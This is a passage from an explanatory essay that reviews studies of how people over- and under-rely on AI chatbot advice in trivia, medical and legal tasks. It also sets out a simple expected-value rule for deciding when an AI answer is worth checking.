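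Putting money at stake helped somewhat. In an experiment with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They saw these rules again with every question. Among participants who could use AI, the money reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. They declined 8% of the questions instead of 2% and got 16% right instead of 11%. Money made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI, so some of those with AI apparently had better answers but used them only when mistakes cost them money. They may also have looked answers up elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record.

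People still lost money on average, though they could have avoided any loss by declining every question. With money at stake, those without AI got 27 questions in 100 right and 32 wrong, losing half a cent per question. Those with AI got 16 right and 76 wrong, losing 6 cents per question.

The advice affected participants even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, with 853 people, the AI system's answer appeared automatically, much as summaries now do in search engines. Without money at stake, people who saw the AI's answer declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who didn't see it.

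### Medical and legal advice

People might be more careful with advice about their health than with film trivia. Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues only imagined being ill, but their task was much closer to real use, and the researchers hadn't planted the chatbots' errors. Part of the problem in that study was that people relied too little on correct information. The chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. So when a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, participants left out every such condition at least nearly half the time.

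The comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the British National Health Service's. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as chatbot users' odds, and they chose the right course of action about as often as chatbot users did. Chatbot users got an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation and listed 1.33. They seem not to have believed everything they read, but they also seem not to have chosen well among the suggestions.

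Leaving a condition out is weaker evidence of underreliance than rejecting advice outright, because a participant who had already decided to see a doctor might not have bothered to list every possibility, even though the instructions asked for all of them. The transcripts and comments show that people approached the task differently. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI system "seemed pretty confident", while another seems to have withheld some information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

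*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 people living in the United Kingdom. Participants read 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, half with an answer from ChatGPT and half with one from a lawyer. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

| Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
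|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Second experiment, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| First experiment, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People preferred ChatGPT's advice when they didn't know who had written it, but the small difference when they did know could be due to chance. In the third experiment, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling the two kinds of advice apart (AUROC 0.59).

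Nobody checked which advice was correct, so a preference for ChatGPT isn't necessarily overreliance. But some answers differed in ways that would matter to a client. One person wanted to build a coloured metal fence, but the council had insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying and looking for alternatives. The lawyer wrote that such a fence usually needs no planning permission if it meets the height limits, and that the rules restrict its colour or material only in special cases, such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, a person who followed ChatGPT's advice could have given up a fence she was entitled to build.

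The lawyers were also unpaid and had to give short summaries, which they rarely do for clients. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than theirs but used harder language, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken complex language as a sign of quality. Participants only said how confident they would feel, and might have asked for a second opinion before actually starting a dispute with the council.

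### What users know and what they think they know

People who know more about a subject should be better at rejecting wrong answers, but they may also reject more right ones. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to rely too little on AI advice and novices too much. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. Professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

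A user who wrongly thinks she is an expert can make the same mistake. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Suppose a woman answers 60% of questions on some topic correctly but believes she answers 95% correctly, and a chatbot answers 90% correctly. If she keeps her own answer whenever they disagree, she gets 60 out of 100 right, which is 30 fewer than if she had always accepted the chatbot's answer.

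This suggests that knowing her own accuracy could help her, even if she didn't learn the subject. If she knew that she was right only 60% of the time, she would have a good reason to defer to the chatbot. Koch also cites a study by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally.

However, using AI can make it harder for people to judge themselves accurately. In experiments by Fernandes and colleagues that Koch also describes, people solved logic problems from a law school entrance test. Using a language model raised their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves most, but this difference shrank or disappeared when people used the model. Koch proposes that people judge their ability by the quality of what they produce, even when much of that quality comes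 from the AI system. If so, some people who succeed because of AI advice may become overconfident and reject good advice later.

Underreliance isn't unique to AI either. Marcoccia and colleagues mention research on advice in general, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion when they would have been more accurate moving halfway. Their own participants relied too much on advice, perhaps because few of them had firm opinions about what they were asked, such as the colour of a turtle.

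### Whether following without checking is a mistake

Accepting nearly everything from a source that is nearly always right may not be a mistake. Shaw and Nave themselves say that it can be best to defer to a system that performs better than you do. Their figures show that it is hard for a moderately selective user to improve on a good source.

Suppose a source gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and people accept and reject them at the same rates as in the first experiment. They accept about 74 of the right answers and reject 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Even if they replace all 4 with correct answers, they end up with 78 right answers, while accepting everything would give them 80. At these rates, being selective can improve on accepting everything only if the source is right less than about 73% of the time. Being selective could have helped in the experiment, where about half of the chatbot's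 answers were wrong. At the rates of the group with pay and feedback, a selective user could get up to 82 right answers from the source with 80 right answers, so more careful scrutiny could be worthwhile.

Whether to check a particular answer depends on four quantities. Let e be the chance that the answer is wrong and L the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Let d be the chance that the check finds an error in time to avoid the loss, and c the cost of the check in time, money or trouble. The check is worth making if

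e × d × L > c

The table gives some invented examples and values the user's time at £12 an hour.

| Answer and check | e | L | d | Expected saving | Cost of check | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film fact for a £1 bet; search online | 10% | £1 | 90% | £0.09 | £0.20 | No |
| A train time; look at the timetable | 5% | £30 | 95% | £1.43 | £0.20 | Yes |
| A contract clause; study it for three hours | 10% | £5,000 | 5% | £25 | £36 | No |
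| The same clause; ask a lawyer | 10% | £5,000 | 90% | £450 | £300 | Yes |

Novices are mostly in the position of the woman with the contract. The stakes are high enough to justify a check, but she would probably miss the error herself, so she does better to pay someone else to check, or not to check at all. A check can also make her reject a right answer. If it does this with probability f, and a right answer is worth G to her, she should subtract (1 − e) × f × G from the expected saving. For someone who only rereads the answer and goes by her impression, this loss may exceed the saving.

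In the film experiments, a participant gained 20 cents by correcting a wrong answer. If she thought the AI system was right nine times in ten, a perfect check was worth 2 cents to her, or six seconds of her time at $12 an hour. In fact the system was nearly always wrong, so the check was worth almost 20 cents, or about a minute. She would have misjudged how often the system was wrong (e), but she could still have weighed the costs sensibly.

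People seem to be more careful with AI answers when they have more reason to check them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which making verification more worthwhile reduced overreliance, and the participants whom Marcoccia and colleagues paid for accuracy also became more careful. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests that people have limited time and attention, and may accept an answer without checking when a task demands more than they can give.

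*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 77 people used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted plausible falsehoods into the chatbot's answers. Participants who let fewer falsehoods through tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit the text they pasted in. Those who let more through often copied whole sections. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot further questions but still accepted the false information. Asking the same source again took time and was unlikely to reveal the error. However, the researchers had set the time limits so that people would need the chatbot to finish, which may have encouraged some of the copying.

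Some failures to check AI answers are hard to excuse. Schneiders and colleagues describe *Mata v. Avianca*, in which an American lawyer in a suit against an airline cited court cases that an AI system had invented, and the court rebuked him. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes and almost always find out whether it exists. Even if only one citation in a hundred were false, the risk to his client and his reputation would have justified checking.

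The rule is also hard to apply without feedback, because the user has to estimate e and may have little idea what it is. Checking can provide that feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot hundreds of similar questions could check 30 of the answers at random, even if no single check is worth the effort. If all 30 are right, she can be fairly confident that the chatbot is wrong less than about one time in ten on such questions. If several are wrong, she knows to check the rest or stop asking.

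People who never check an AI's answers may also become worse at checking them. Shaw and Nave mention research on endoscopy, the examination of the body with a small camera, in which doctors who had repeatedly relied on an AI system did worse without it. Koch describes an experiment with 994 students, in which those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse than other students on a later test without it. A version designed to protect learning largely prevented the worse test results. A patient who could never read a scan has no such skill to lose, but she depends on her doctor to notice when the system is wrong, and a doctor who loses the skill is less likely to notice.
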